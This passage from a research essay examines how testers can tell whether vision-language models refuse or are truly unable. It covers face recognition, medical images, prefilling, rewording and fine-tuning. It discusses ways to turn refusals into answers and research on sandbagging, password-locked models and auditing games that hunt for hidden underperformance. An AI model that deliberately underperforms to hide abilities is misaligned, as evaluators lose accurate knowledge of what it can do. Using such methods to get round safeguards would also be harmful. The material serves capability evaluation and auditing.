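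Narayan and colleagues attribute the relatively poor results of commercial models on demographic questions and "face analysis" (expressions and attributes such as beards) mainly to content moderation. Their figures make refusals a strong explanation only for GPT-4o, and only on some tasks. GPT-4o scored 62.3% on face analysis, one point behind the best model. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the other commercial model, scored 67.4% on the demographic questions, about two points behind the best.

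When GPT-4o was given five low-resolution photographs and asked which ones showed the same person as the first, it replied that it couldn't determine whether the same person appeared in several images. This reply is hard to classify. It could be an evidence-based refusal, because the faces were blurry, or a policy refusal, because the question was about identity. GPT-4o scored 49% on this task, the highest of any model, so neither the blur nor a policy stopped it from answering about half of the questions correctly.

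These results would have been easier to interpret with a published count of refusals, which some benchmarks provide. *HourVideo* (2024), a test with 12,976 questions about 500 videos, reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro left 16.45% of them unanswered. It lists video content filtering, privacy and undisclosed factors as possible reasons. The count shows how much of the test the model attempted, but not why it left any particular question unanswered.

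### A model that could not name the faces

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, found a much clearer case of inability while selecting celebrities that their models could recognise for an experiment on matching faces. They used an image generator to turn one photograph of each person into four new pictures with different poses and lighting, then asked the models who the person was. Five models from the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families each recognised 8 to 11 of the 14 celebrities in at least one picture.

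The InternVL3.5 models recognised so few people that the researchers left them out of the face experiment. To confirm the failure, they also tested the models on some even more famous people. InternVL3.5-14B, shown 84 pictures of 21 people, gave the right name 9 times, gave a wrong name 65 times, and replied 10 times that it was unable to identify the person.

It named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all eight of their pictures and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four. It mistook Lionel Messi for Ronaldo twice and Bruce Lee for the actor Tony Leung twice. It correctly identified none of the 28 pictures of the seven members of the South Korean band BTS, and answered "Park Yohan" for ten of them.

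A policy against naming people would not explain why the model offered 65 wrong names and named two presidents every time. The model was also using the pictures, since it usually gave the Korean singers Korean men's names. It had learned at least one of the correct names, because it called the BTS member J-Hope "Jungkook", the name of another member of the band. It apparently detected the general appearance of a face but could not connect most faces with the right name.

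Three features of the experiment may have affected these results. The prompt told the model to reply with a single sentence naming the person and nothing else, which encourages guessing, so a freer prompt might have produced fewer wrong names and more answers that it didn't know. The generated pictures may have been imperfect likenesses, although the Qwen and Gemma models recognised most of the celebrities they were shown. The researchers also tried only a direct question, and stronger elicitation might have brought out more correct names, though it would have to raise the number far above 9 out of 84 to change the conclusion.

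Of the ten replies in which InternVL3.5-14B did not offer a name, three were about Jackie Chan, three about the businessman Jack Ma, two about the actor Jet Li and two about Ronaldo. Read alone, any of these replies would mean the same as GPT-4o's "I don't know who this person is." A tester can tell the cases apart only from other results. InternVL3.5-14B was usually wrong when it did give a name, whereas GPT-4o did well on related tasks that used the same kind of photograph.

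### Recognising something and still getting the question wrong

Some failures lie between these cases, because a model can recognise what a picture shows and still be unable to answer a question about it. In the study by Ashok and colleagues described earlier, accuracy roughly halved when the picture rather than the text identified the subject of the question. The paper reports a larger average fall, 58.95%, because it compares against the models' results with both the picture and the name.

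The gap was widest for handwritten digits. The researchers asked models for sums such as "the digit in the image + 17". Models got 98.66% of these sums right when the text gave the digit, but 31.28% when only the image showed it, although they had identified the same digits correctly in a separate question. No developer has a reason to forbid adding 17 to a digit, so the wrong answers reflect inability, even though the models could do each step separately.

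The study covered everyday objects, food, landmarks and digits but not faces, and its models are now old, so it is unclear how large the gap would be for faces in current models. The study still matters for designing face tests, because a question like "Which band does this man sing in?" requires the model to recall a fact as well as recognise the man. A model that can name him could fail that question for reasons unrelated to policy, and a tester who used only such questions would underestimate how many faces the model can recognise.

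### Matching faces without naming anyone

When a policy forbids the task a tester wants to measure, the tester can try a proxy task that uses some of the same abilities but that the model will perform. The usual proxy for naming people is face matching, in which the model judges whether two photographs show the same person and no name appears in the question or the answer.

Leaving out the language model removes refusals from this task. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested 41 models by turning photographs into vectors and counting a pair as a match if the similarity between its vectors exceeded a threshold. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs, they matched 96.77% of pairs showing the same person (the true match rate) when the threshold was set so that 1% of pairs showing different people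 also matched (the false match rate).

This shows that a general-purpose image encoder can preserve enough detail to tell faces apart, without special training on the test photographs. It doesn't show that a language model attached to the encoder can use this detail, or that it has learned whose face is whose.

Complete VLMs vary widely in how well they match faces. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results on the same collection, including 93.50% accuracy for ChatGPT in a 2024 study and 93.28% for Qwen2-VL-7B in a 2026 one. Other models do much worse. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives error rates for a different collection, at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Four of the weaker general-purpose models had rates between 16.17% (Valley2) and 33.69%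 (Qwen2-VL-2B), where blind guessing would give 50%. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B produced only two different similarity scores across the whole test, so its failure may reflect how it uses numbers as much as how well it compares faces.

Matching scores also depend on the photographs. All the models in that study did worse on another collection, which the researchers attribute to there being fewer pictures of each person (a median of 3 instead of 9). Estrada-Real and colleagues describe an earlier study in which VLMs matched faces better when the photographs were less tightly cropped, which suggests that the models use the surroundings as well as the face. A good matching score may therefore overstate how well a model recognises faces.

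If a model matches faces well but declines to name anyone, as GPT-4o often seems to have done in *FaceXBench*, it probably isn't declining because it can't make out faces. But matching faces doesn't show that the model knows any names, because a person can see that two photographs show the same stranger. To show that the model can name people but refuses to, a tester would need to get correct names from it, as in the 2023 test on 100 celebrities.

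A poor matching score is weak evidence that a model cannot name people. In the table above, LLaVA-1.5-13B chose the right celebrity in 54.3% of questions but did no better than chance at matching, so its matching score would have been a poor guide to its naming score. It may have recognised some celebrities but struggled with questions that contained several pictures, which Narayan and colleagues found harder for models in general. Or it may have recognised few of them and ruled out options by gender.

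A policy may also forbid the proxy task. OpenAI's 2023 list covered requests to say whether two photographs show the same person, so a low matching score for GPT-4V could have had the same cause as its 0% for naming. GPT-4o scored 78% on matching, so it answered most of the matching questions in that test. Before using matching as a proxy, a tester should check whether the policy forbids it.

Matching is also partly tied to naming. In the main face experiment by Shahgir and colleagues, models saw one face and had to find the same person among four other faces. Some trials used celebrities the model could name, and others used artificial faces. The researchers used only East Asian men so that the models could not rely on gender or ethnicity to find the match. Guessing would score 25%.

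| Model | Celebrities it could name | Unknown faces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.2% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.9% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.8% | 32.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.4% | 36.5% |

Every model was better at matching the faces of people it could name. The researchers argue, based on evidence from the models' internal activations, that models name each face where they can and then compare the names. If they are right, a high matching score on famous faces comes partly from recognising the people.

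This suggests that a model that refuses to name people could be tested by comparing its matching scores for famous and unknown faces, using pictures of similar quality. Clearly higher scores for the famous faces would suggest that the model recognises them, even if it never names them. This would not be proof, because a model might represent a face more precisely after seeing it many times in training without having learned whose it is. Shahgir and colleagues ran the comparison only on models that did not refuse to name people, so it is not yet known whether a model that refuses would show the same advantage for famous faces.

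## What do rewording the question and starting the answer show?

A tester can reword the question or prefill the start of the reply while keeping the same image and task, rather than switching to a proxy task such as face matching. Either method can turn a refusal into an answer, but the tester then has to find out whether that answer came from the image or from a guess.

### Rewording questions about medical images

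Medical images suit these tests because models often decline to interpret them and testers usually have the correct diagnosis. In *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4V with their own model, PathChat, on 52 microscope images of tissue. Each question offered ten possible diagnoses. The researchers asked each question once with the image alone and once with clinical context, such as the patient's age, sex, history and scan results. GPT-4V sometimes replied that it could not interpret pathology images and recommended a medical professional. When it did, they sent the same request again, up to three times in all.

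GPT-4V answered 28 of the 52 questions when given only the image and 47 when also given context. The 19 extra answers do not show that it could read those images, because the context may have pointed to the diagnosis without them. Adding information to a question can change whether a model is able to answer, as well as whether it refuses.

With context, GPT-4V scored higher both because it refused less often and because its answers were better. Lu and colleagues counted refusals as wrong and reported 25% correct (13 answers) with the image alone and 63.5% (33 answers) with context. Among the questions that GPT-4V answered, it got 46% and 70% right. If it had answered the same 47 questions that it answered with context, but at the 46% rate, it would have got about 22 right. By this rough estimate, 9 of the 20 extra correct answers came from fewer refusals and 11 from better answers. PathChat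 did much worse when it received only the context, so it was clearly using the images. A tester would need to run the same context-only test on GPT-4V before attributing its extra answers to the images.

Refusals explained only part of why GPT-4V scored lower than PathChat. GPT-4V refused to answer 38 of 260 open-ended questions, even after three attempts. On the 235 questions where two pathologists agreed about every model's answer, GPT-4V got 52.3% right and PathChat 78.7%. Leaving out the questions that GPT-4V refused raised its score to 59.9% and PathChat's to 81.2%, which narrowed the gap from 26 points to 21.

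A cleaner test changes the wording without adding facts about the patient. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on brain tumours, pneumonia, skin cancer and breast cancer. They used 100 images for each disease, half of which showed the disease, so guessing would score 50%. They asked each question in six ways, with and without an instruction to answer in one word. GPT-5.1 marked every reply as correct, incorrect or refused, and counted replies too vague to be an answer as refused.

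The table shows the average percentages across all four diseases and six wordings. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Model | One-word instruction | Correct | Incorrect | Refused | Correct among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | No | 17 | 11 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaVA | Yes | 58 | 42 | 0 | 58 |
| MedGemma | No | 36 | 27 | 38 | 57 |
| MedGemma | Yes | 68 | 32 | 1 | 68 |
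| Gemma | No | 45 | 35 | 20 | 56 |
| Gemma | Yes | 45 | 34 | 22 | 57 |

The instruction stopped LLaVA's refusals and more than tripled its correct answers, but most of the answers that replaced refusals were guesses. LLaVA scored 58%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin for every image. When it did answer, its accuracy was slightly lower with the instruction than without it.

MedGemma's refusals fell by 37 points and its score rose by 32. Guessing on the questions it stopped refusing would have added about 18 points. Its longer replies had therefore reflected only part of its ability, although the instruction may also have improved its answers to questions it was not refusing.

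The instruction made almost no difference to Gemma, so a tester who tried nothing else might have concluded that no wording would reduce its refusals. Other changes had a large effect on its refusals. The next table shows Gemma's results on the 100 chest X-rays, always with the one-word instruction. The last column, which is not in the paper, counts half of the refusals as correct, as if Gemma had answered those questions by flipping a coin.

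| Question | Refused | Correct | Incorrect | Correct with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this image contain pneumonia? | 84 | 15 | 1 | 57 |
| The same, with a list of signs to consider | 45 | 41 | 14 | 63.5 |
| Is this image abnormal? | 10 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| Two options, pneumonia first | 6 | 56 | 38 | 59 |
| Two options, no pneumonia first | 1 | 52 | 47 | 52.5 |
| Is this image normal? | 0 | 56 | 44 | 56 |

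Refusals ranged from 0 to 84%, but the last column varies much less. Gemma seems to have been able only to guess at most of the X-rays it refused under the direct question. It was right on 15 of the 16 it answered, which guessing would achieve about once in 4,000 tries. It apparently detected pneumonia in a few clear cases and declined most of the rest. Scoring only the answered questions would have put its accuracy at 94%.

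Forced answers can also hide an ability. LLaVA-Med, the fourth model, scored exactly 50% on pneumonia under all six wordings because it gave the same answer for every X-ray. A model that does this may still have detected differences between the images. MedGemma never refused, but it got 56% right when the pneumonia option came first and 75% when it came second. A tester should therefore try several wordings and both orders of the options before treating a low score as inability.

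### Asking for a description instead of a diagnosis

If a model avoids giving a diagnosis, a tester can ask it only to describe the image and get the diagnosis separately. McLaughlin and colleagues asked the four models for detailed descriptions that a physician could use. GPT-5.1 then read each description, without seeing the image, and answered whether the disease was present. This eliminated the refusals.

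Rewording the question and starting the answer recovered little extra ability. The researchers report improvements in the F1 score, which combines the share of diseased images that a model catches with the share of its positive diagnoses that are right. Gemma's F1 score for skin cancer rose by 23 points to 65%, but a model that answers "yes" every time gets 67% on a set where half the images show the disease. For pneumonia, MedGemma's descriptions led to the correct answer about 70% of the time, the same rate as its direct answers. For breast cancer, the descriptions were no better than chance.

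The method works only for information that the model writes down. If a description omits a shadow on the lung, the model may have missed the shadow, or detected it and left it out. Models can also describe things they have not seen. *MIRAGE* reports that Gemini-3-Pro, when asked about medical scans that nobody had supplied, often described them and diagnosed serious diseases. These descriptions looked no different from descriptions of real images. A tester who uses descriptions to get around refusals therefore also needs a no-image control.

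### How prefilling works

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and the reply so far. It picks one, adds it to the reply and repeats the process. With x for the image, q for the question and a for a reply of L tokens, the probability of the whole reply is

$$p(a \mid x, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(a_i \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1}, x, q)$$

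Each token depends on the ones before it, so the first few can largely determine how the reply continues. A reply that starts with an apology will usually become a refusal, while one that starts in the middle of a description will usually keep describing, because similar sentences continued that way in the model's training text.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* describes a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to decline when an image did not fit the question. The model also declined 29.2% of questions with the right image. When the researchers made the first token of its refusal less likely and changed nothing else, that rate fell to 10%. This model had learned to decline in one or two fixed sentences, so its refusals all began alike. Ordinary refusals begin in more varied ways, so the first token may matter less for them.

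Prefilling is a stronger version of the same change. The tester writes the first k tokens, and the model computes only what follows:

$$p(a_{k+1}, \ldots, a_L \mid a_1, \ldots, a_k, x, q)$$

When the tester writes the first words of the answer, the image, question and weights stay the same. The model continues from after the point where a refusal would normally begin, so the continuation shows what it would have said if it had started to answer. A tester with access to the model's output probabilities could also read them without fixing any words, which is closer to probing.

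A prefilling test might go as follows.

1. The tester collects questions that the model refuses and whose answers the tester knows.
2. The tester writes one neutral opening for all of them. For a photograph of Stonehenge, it would lead up to the name of the monument and stop before it. It must not mention stones or England, because a hint could produce the right name without the photograph.
3. The model continues from the opening. The tester records whether the continuation is a correct answer, a wrong answer or a return to refusing.
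4. The tester repeats the test with the photographs removed and the opening unchanged.
5. The tester also uses the opening on questions that the model answers willingly.

The last step measures any drop in accuracy caused by the method itself. If a model normally gets 80% of such questions right but only 60% when it has to continue from the tester's words, its score on the refused questions is probably too low as well.

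No published study appears to prefill VLMs on image questions they have refused, so it is unknown how well the method works for images. The nearest experiments use instructions instead. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) gave language models factual questions that they could leave unanswered. It then changed the system prompt to make them answer the questions they had refused, which showed how often they would have been right. *JMed48k* did something similar with image questions, but after removing the images.

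### A model forced to answer will guess

A model that must answer will do so even if it has nothing to base the answer on. In the *JMed48k* experiment, for example, the researchers knew that the models could not see the evidence, because the figures had been removed from the Japanese medical exam questions. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini refused 746 of these questions. The researchers then asked the refused questions again, still without the figures, but gave the models permission to guess.

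The models now answered 725 of the 746 questions. GPT-5 got 25% right and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, while random choice would get about 20%. The researchers describe this as near chance. With so many questions, the small excess is probably real, as would be expected if the text sometimes helps to rule out an option. Forcing an answer removed almost all the refusals but didn't reveal any ability to read the figures, which were missing from the questions.

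Many models guess even when nobody forces them to. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* paired each of 1,000 questions with four images: the right image, an all-black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as a different chest X-ray) and a wrong image of another kind. A judge model counted how often replies treated an invalid image as if it supported the question.

The unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B did this for 73.9% of the black images, 37.5% of the wrong images of the same kind and 23.7% of the unrelated ones. Its overall rate was 45%, and nine other unmodified models had rates between 49% and 88%. The true rates are probably lower, because human checkers confirmed only about 60% of the cases the judge flagged.

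Instructions changed these rates a lot. On a smaller set of 500 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 44.7% of the invalid cases without added instructions. Telling it to answer directly raised this to 89.9%, and telling it to abstain lowered it to 7%, but the model then also declined 38% of the questions that came with the right image.

Pressure to answer therefore removes justified refusals along with unjustified ones. The same thing happened when the researchers made the first token of a refusal less likely. The trained model declined fewer questions that came with the right image, but it also answered when the image was invalid 10.3% of the time, up from 6%.

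### Correcting for guesses

To account for guessing, the tester can compare the model's accuracy with and without the images. Suppose a model refuses 200 four-option questions about photographs, but answers all of them when the tester prefills the start of its response. It gets 55% right, where random choice would get 25%. The tester then removes the photographs and asks the questions again with the same opening.

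If the model still gets 50% right without the photographs, the text of the questions explains most of its success. The photographs added 5 points, which could easily be luck with 200 questions. If it gets 25% right, the photographs added 30 points, and the model must have read many of them.

The tester can turn this into a rough estimate. Suppose the model reads the answer from the photograph in a share s of the questions, and does as well on the others as it does without photographs. If A is its accuracy with photographs and B its accuracy without them, then

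$$A = s + (1 - s)B \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{A - B}{1 - B}$$

This gives 10% for the model that scores 50% without photographs and 40% for the one that scores 25%. The estimate is too low if images sometimes mislead the model. In one *JMed48k* question about a vomiting baby, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out from the text alone that the condition was harmless and chose the correct treatment. When it was also given the X-ray, it diagnosed a twisted bowel and recommended emergency surgery.

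Comparing a score with chance is not enough, because real benchmarks often resemble the 50% case. *MIRAGE* reports that four leading models of early 2026 kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average when tested on six common benchmarks without the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. This model beat radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from the same benchmark, although it had never received an image.

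How much an image helps a model also varies by subject. In the ten areas covered by *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, which include chest X-rays, documents and video frames, adding the images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points. A tester who wants to know how well a model guesses about landmarks therefore has to test it with questions about landmarks.

#### Keeping the control comparable

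The prompt should be identical with and without the image. *MIRAGE* found that GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt mentioned that the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the image was left out without comment. A control that announces the missing image may therefore underestimate how well the model can guess, and so exaggerate how much it gains from seeing the image.

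Using a blank image as a control is also different from using no image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, found that attaching a blank image to a text request clearly changed how readily models refused in 17 of 22 settings. They refused more readily in some of these and less readily in others.

The model may also refuse the control, as Gemma-4-31B did with nearly all the spatial questions when Suhas and colleagues removed the photographs. Lu and colleagues trained PathChat to decline when a user asked about an image without uploading one. The tester must decide how to score such refusals, and the choice can change the result considerably. The table shows how many percentage points the images added in *JMed48k* under three scoring rules.

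| How refusals without images count | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong answers | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| Left out | 17.0 | 12.2 |
| At the accuracy of forced guesses | 20.1 | 18.1 |

When asked the questions without the images, GPT-5 mini refused 20.3% of them and GPT-5 refused 11.2%. Counting these refusals as wrong answers understates how well the models can guess, and so overstates how much the images help. Leaving them out probably has the opposite effect, because the models were most likely to refuse the questions that depended on the images. Using the accuracy of forced guesses is the best of the three methods for measuring how much the images help, because it estimates what the model would have scored if it had answered every question. A prefilling test can avoid the problem by starting the answer with the same words with and without the image, as long as the model doesn't go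 back to refusing.

A control score far below chance suggests that refusals lowered it. Without the images, GPT-5 mini got only 8.1% right on one set of questions where chance was about 20%. The researchers attribute this to refusals.

The answer options in those 185 questions are pictures, so the text cannot favour one option over another. A model must look at the pictures to score above chance, unless it has memorised the exam. The commercial models averaged 58.6%, the general open models 43.8% and the models specialised for medicine 19.8%. The low average is good evidence that the specialised models, as a group, were unable to answer these questions, although some also favoured particular options or gave their answers in the wrong format. A tester could write similar questions about subjects that a model refuses to discuss, with much less risk of clues in the text.

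### Who can prefill, and what changes when the model reasons first

Prefilling is less widely available than it used to be. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends it for ordinary tasks such as skipping introductions, setting the format of an answer and keeping a character consistent in role-play.

Anthropic removed support for prefilling in Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Prefilled requests to both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return an error, according to the *Model Migration Guide*. The example in the older guide uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in October 2025, so outside testers cannot prefill that model through the API either.

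Other companies set their own rules on prefilling, and a tester can check whether it works by trying it with a harmless question. Prefilling works if the reply continues from the middle of the tester's sentence. If the model starts a fresh reply, the interface has probably treated the opening as a finished message, and a refusal that follows is not evidence of how the model would respond to prefilling. Anyone running a model with open weights can prefill its replies, because they control the whole sequence of tokens. But an open model's response to prefilling is weak evidence about a different, closed model.

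Reasoning complicates the method even where prefilling is possible. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the tester has to choose where to put the prefilled opening.

Prefilling the start of the answer so that the model skips its reasoning may remove some ability along with the refusal. For example, Venhoff and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped most of the VLMs they tested recall facts from images.

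The tester can instead let the model reason and then start the answer. This keeps the benefit of the reasoning, but the reasoning may end in a decision to refuse. The forced answer would then contradict the text just before it, and the model might go back to refusing or answer carelessly. With an open model, the tester can try both methods and use questions the model doesn't refuse to measure how much each one worsens the model's answers.

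Closed models may not let testers turn off reasoning. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that users cannot do so with this model, that any reply can begin with reasoning, and that the API leaves the reasoning text blank by default. When such a model refuses, a tester cannot easily tell whether the reasoning mentioned a policy, a blurred image or something else.

Testers can still reword questions to these models, but they have to check which part of the service produced the reply. When one of Opus 5.5's safety classifiers declines a request, the response includes the policy area, so the tester can set that case aside as a refusal by a filter. Programmers can also have declined requests retried automatically on another model. If a tester leaves that option on, an answer that seems to show what Opus 5.5 can do may have come from a different model. Developers can more simply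 test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse.

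## What does fine-tuning a refusing model show?

Unlike rewording and prefilling, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The tester trains the model on a few questions it refuses, each paired with a correct answer, and then tests it on other questions. Suppose a VLM refuses to name landmarks but, after training on photographs of five of them, including Stonehenge and the Colosseum, correctly names 150 of 200 others. The examples contained only five names, so the model must have learned the other 150 before fine-tuning.

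The fine-tuning may instead have taught the model the ability. This is more plausible for skills than for names, because a few examples can demonstrate a general method. Training can add an ability even when it changes only a small part of the model. Lee and colleagues trained a connector with less than 0.01% as many parameters as the language model. They left the language model unchanged, and it had no image abilities of its own, but training the connector was enough to let the system answer questions about images.

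Four controls help to separate the two explanations:

- Use very few examples, so that they can teach little.
- Test the model on content that the examples don't cover, such as other landmarks.
- Train it on poor or wrong answers. If its answers to other questions become better than the examples, it did not learn that from the examples.
- Give the same training to a model known to lack the ability, and measure how much it improves.

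### Recovering an ability that researchers hid

When a model refuses an ordinary request, we don't know for certain what it could have answered, so we can't check whether a conclusion drawn from fine-tuning it is correct. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by using password-locked language models, which answer well only when the prompt contains a password. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but it couldn't include a French dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability.

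Their training data, slightly simplified, was

$$D = \{(x,\ y_{\text{weak}})\} \cup \{(\text{password} + x,\ y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

Here x is a question, y_weak is a much weaker model's answer, and y_strong is a strong model's answer. The researchers then tried to recover the good answers without the password, and compared the resulting score with the model's score with the password.

The researchers did this with models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 faulty programs whose mistakes the model had to explain, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For the three tasks with long answers, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than four. For MMLU, it took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest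 that a full worked answer gives a model more to learn from than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

Only the explanations of faulty programs stayed well below the password score, even with many correct examples. When the researchers used answers from the strong model instead, scores on all four tasks came very close to the password score. The examples had therefore caused the shortfall, and a tester who saw only the first result would have underestimated the model.

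#### Which examples unlock which questions

The researchers also trained on 512 examples from one area and tested on others. In mathematics, training on one branch or difficulty level completely unlocked the rest. When they locked a single model on both programming and mathematics, training on one usually unlocked the other too, even if each had its own password. On MMLU, the results varied by subject.

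Examples from an area the researchers never locked had much less effect. So training a VLM to name animals, which it already does, may have no effect on its refusals to name landmarks. The training examples have to come from the questions it refuses, and the test should use other refused questions whose answers the examples don't reveal.

The lock may have been easy to remove because the researchers added it late, with only a little training. They tested this with tiny models (18 million parameters) that learned to apply chains of simple functions to numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of training also unlocked after a small number of examples, though they needed two to four times as many as models that acquired it later.

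#### Poor examples and no examples

A tester may not have correct answers to train on, so Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model. The locked models became more accurate than Llama-7B, and they could not have learned that extra accuracy from its answers alone. The researchers also tried answers from the weak model that the locked models were already imitating, and accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers were no better than what the locked models were already producing, so the improvement probably came from the hidden ability.

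When trained on Llama-7B's answers, though, the models often stayed far below the scores they reached with the password. A low score after training on poor examples is therefore weak evidence of inability. The researchers note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, in which the company fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

A tester who can recognise a correct answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, the locked model produced 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

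A VLM that refuses every photograph would present the same problem in an extreme form, because it would never give a correct name for reinforcement learning to reward. The tester would first have to get it to answer. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on mediocre examples combined with reinforcement learning often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd et al., 2026) uses the same combination, starting with the weak examples.

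### False alarms in the auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models had a hidden ability, but Taylor and colleagues tested whether people who didn't know could find out. A red team prepared five language models, and a blue team had to say which ones were underperforming and on which tests. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on puzzles that involve breaking into computer systems. Both were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The other three had no hidden abilities, though the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, as distractions.

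Without fine-tuning, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly after 160 hours of work. It suspected all three innocent models and concluded that only Cedar was fit for release. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. For each test, it trained a model repeatedly on one correct answer written by a stronger model. This raised Cedar's scores so much that the team became 96% confident that Cedar was hiding something. It still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles. When the researchers trained Oak on them after the game, its score rose by 35 percentage points.

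One example was therefore enough to recover the hidden abilities of both models. But the same training also improved models that had no hidden abilities. One of them gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the blue team remained convinced that it did have some. Llama-3.1-8B, which the team knew had none, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. A single example can teach everything a test requires if the questions are similar enough. Most models came close to a perfect score at noughts and crosses after one example, because their opponent always made the same moves and they only had to repeat the game in the example.

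Part of these gains may come from how the blue team measured them. It tested each model at several points during training and kept the highest score. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so it can suggest a gain even if training did nothing.

The size of a gain can also mislead. It helps to express it as a share of the hidden ability, using the score with the password as the maximum:

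$$R = \frac{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{locked}}}{A_{\text{password}} - A_{\text{locked}}}$$

If R is 1, training recovered exactly what the password would have unlocked. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from the password, so its R was about 2.7. Well over half of the gain from training came from something other than the ability the red team had hidden. Someone testing a model that refuses has no password, so they cannot calculate R or detect such an excess.

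A comparison model can be used to correct roughly for what the training itself adds. Suppose fine-tuning on five examples raises a refusing VLM's accuracy on other landmarks from 5% to 60%, and raises the accuracy of a second VLM, which always answers but knows few landmarks, from 8% to 18%. The training itself seems to add about 10 points, so around 45 of the refusing model's 55 points probably came from names it already knew. For faces, InternVL3.5-14B could be the comparison model, because it answered most questions about celebrities and got most of them wrong.

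#### Training on one task and testing on another

The blue team also hoped that only a model with a hidden ability would improve on tasks it had not trained on. An example from the science questions raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking puzzles and by 41 at noughts and crosses. But Llama-3.1-8B gained as much on the reasoning tasks from a programming example as from an example of those tasks, so this kind of improvement did not distinguish a model with a hidden ability from one without. Oak barely improved this way. It was underperforming only on the hacking puzzles, where examples from other tests had no effect. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that examples from an unlocked area do little.

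Taylor and colleagues conclude that recovering a hidden ability is easier than proving that a model was hiding one. Recovering the ability may be enough for a tester who only wants to know what a model can do after elicitation, but finding out why the model refused also requires the comparison.

### When a few examples aren't enough

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which fine-tuning did worse than much simpler methods. The experiments used two kinds of test model from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of elicitation techniques. One kind is password-locked. The other, called circuit-broken, has had further training that changes both its answers and its internal activations when the password is missing. The table shows the percentage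 of questions that versions of the model Mistral answered correctly without the password. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power by training only a small set of added weights.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
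| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

On the password-locked models, prefilling recovered far more performance than either form of fine-tuning. A tester who tried only fine-tuning might have concluded that these models could do little better than guess.

The number of examples is probably part of the reason. Niyigaba and colleagues used four examples in their main comparison, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. But it can't be the whole reason, because fine-tuning worked well on one of the circuit-broken models. No method was best for all four models, so a tester should try several methods before reporting inability.

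Results from so few examples also vary a lot between runs. In another experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-32B to answer science questions wrongly and then fine-tuned it on four correct answers. Over five runs its accuracy averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points. A tester who did only one run could have seen near-complete recovery or almost none. The variation shrank with eight and sixteen examples. If fine-tuning fails to get a refusing VLM to describe an image, this variation is a reason to repeat the training with different examples before drawing a conclusion.

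### Finding the hidden ability without retraining

Two studies from 2026 avoid the rival explanation by changing a model's computation without changing its weights. If a small change of this kind restores correct answers, it is very unlikely to have taught them to the model.

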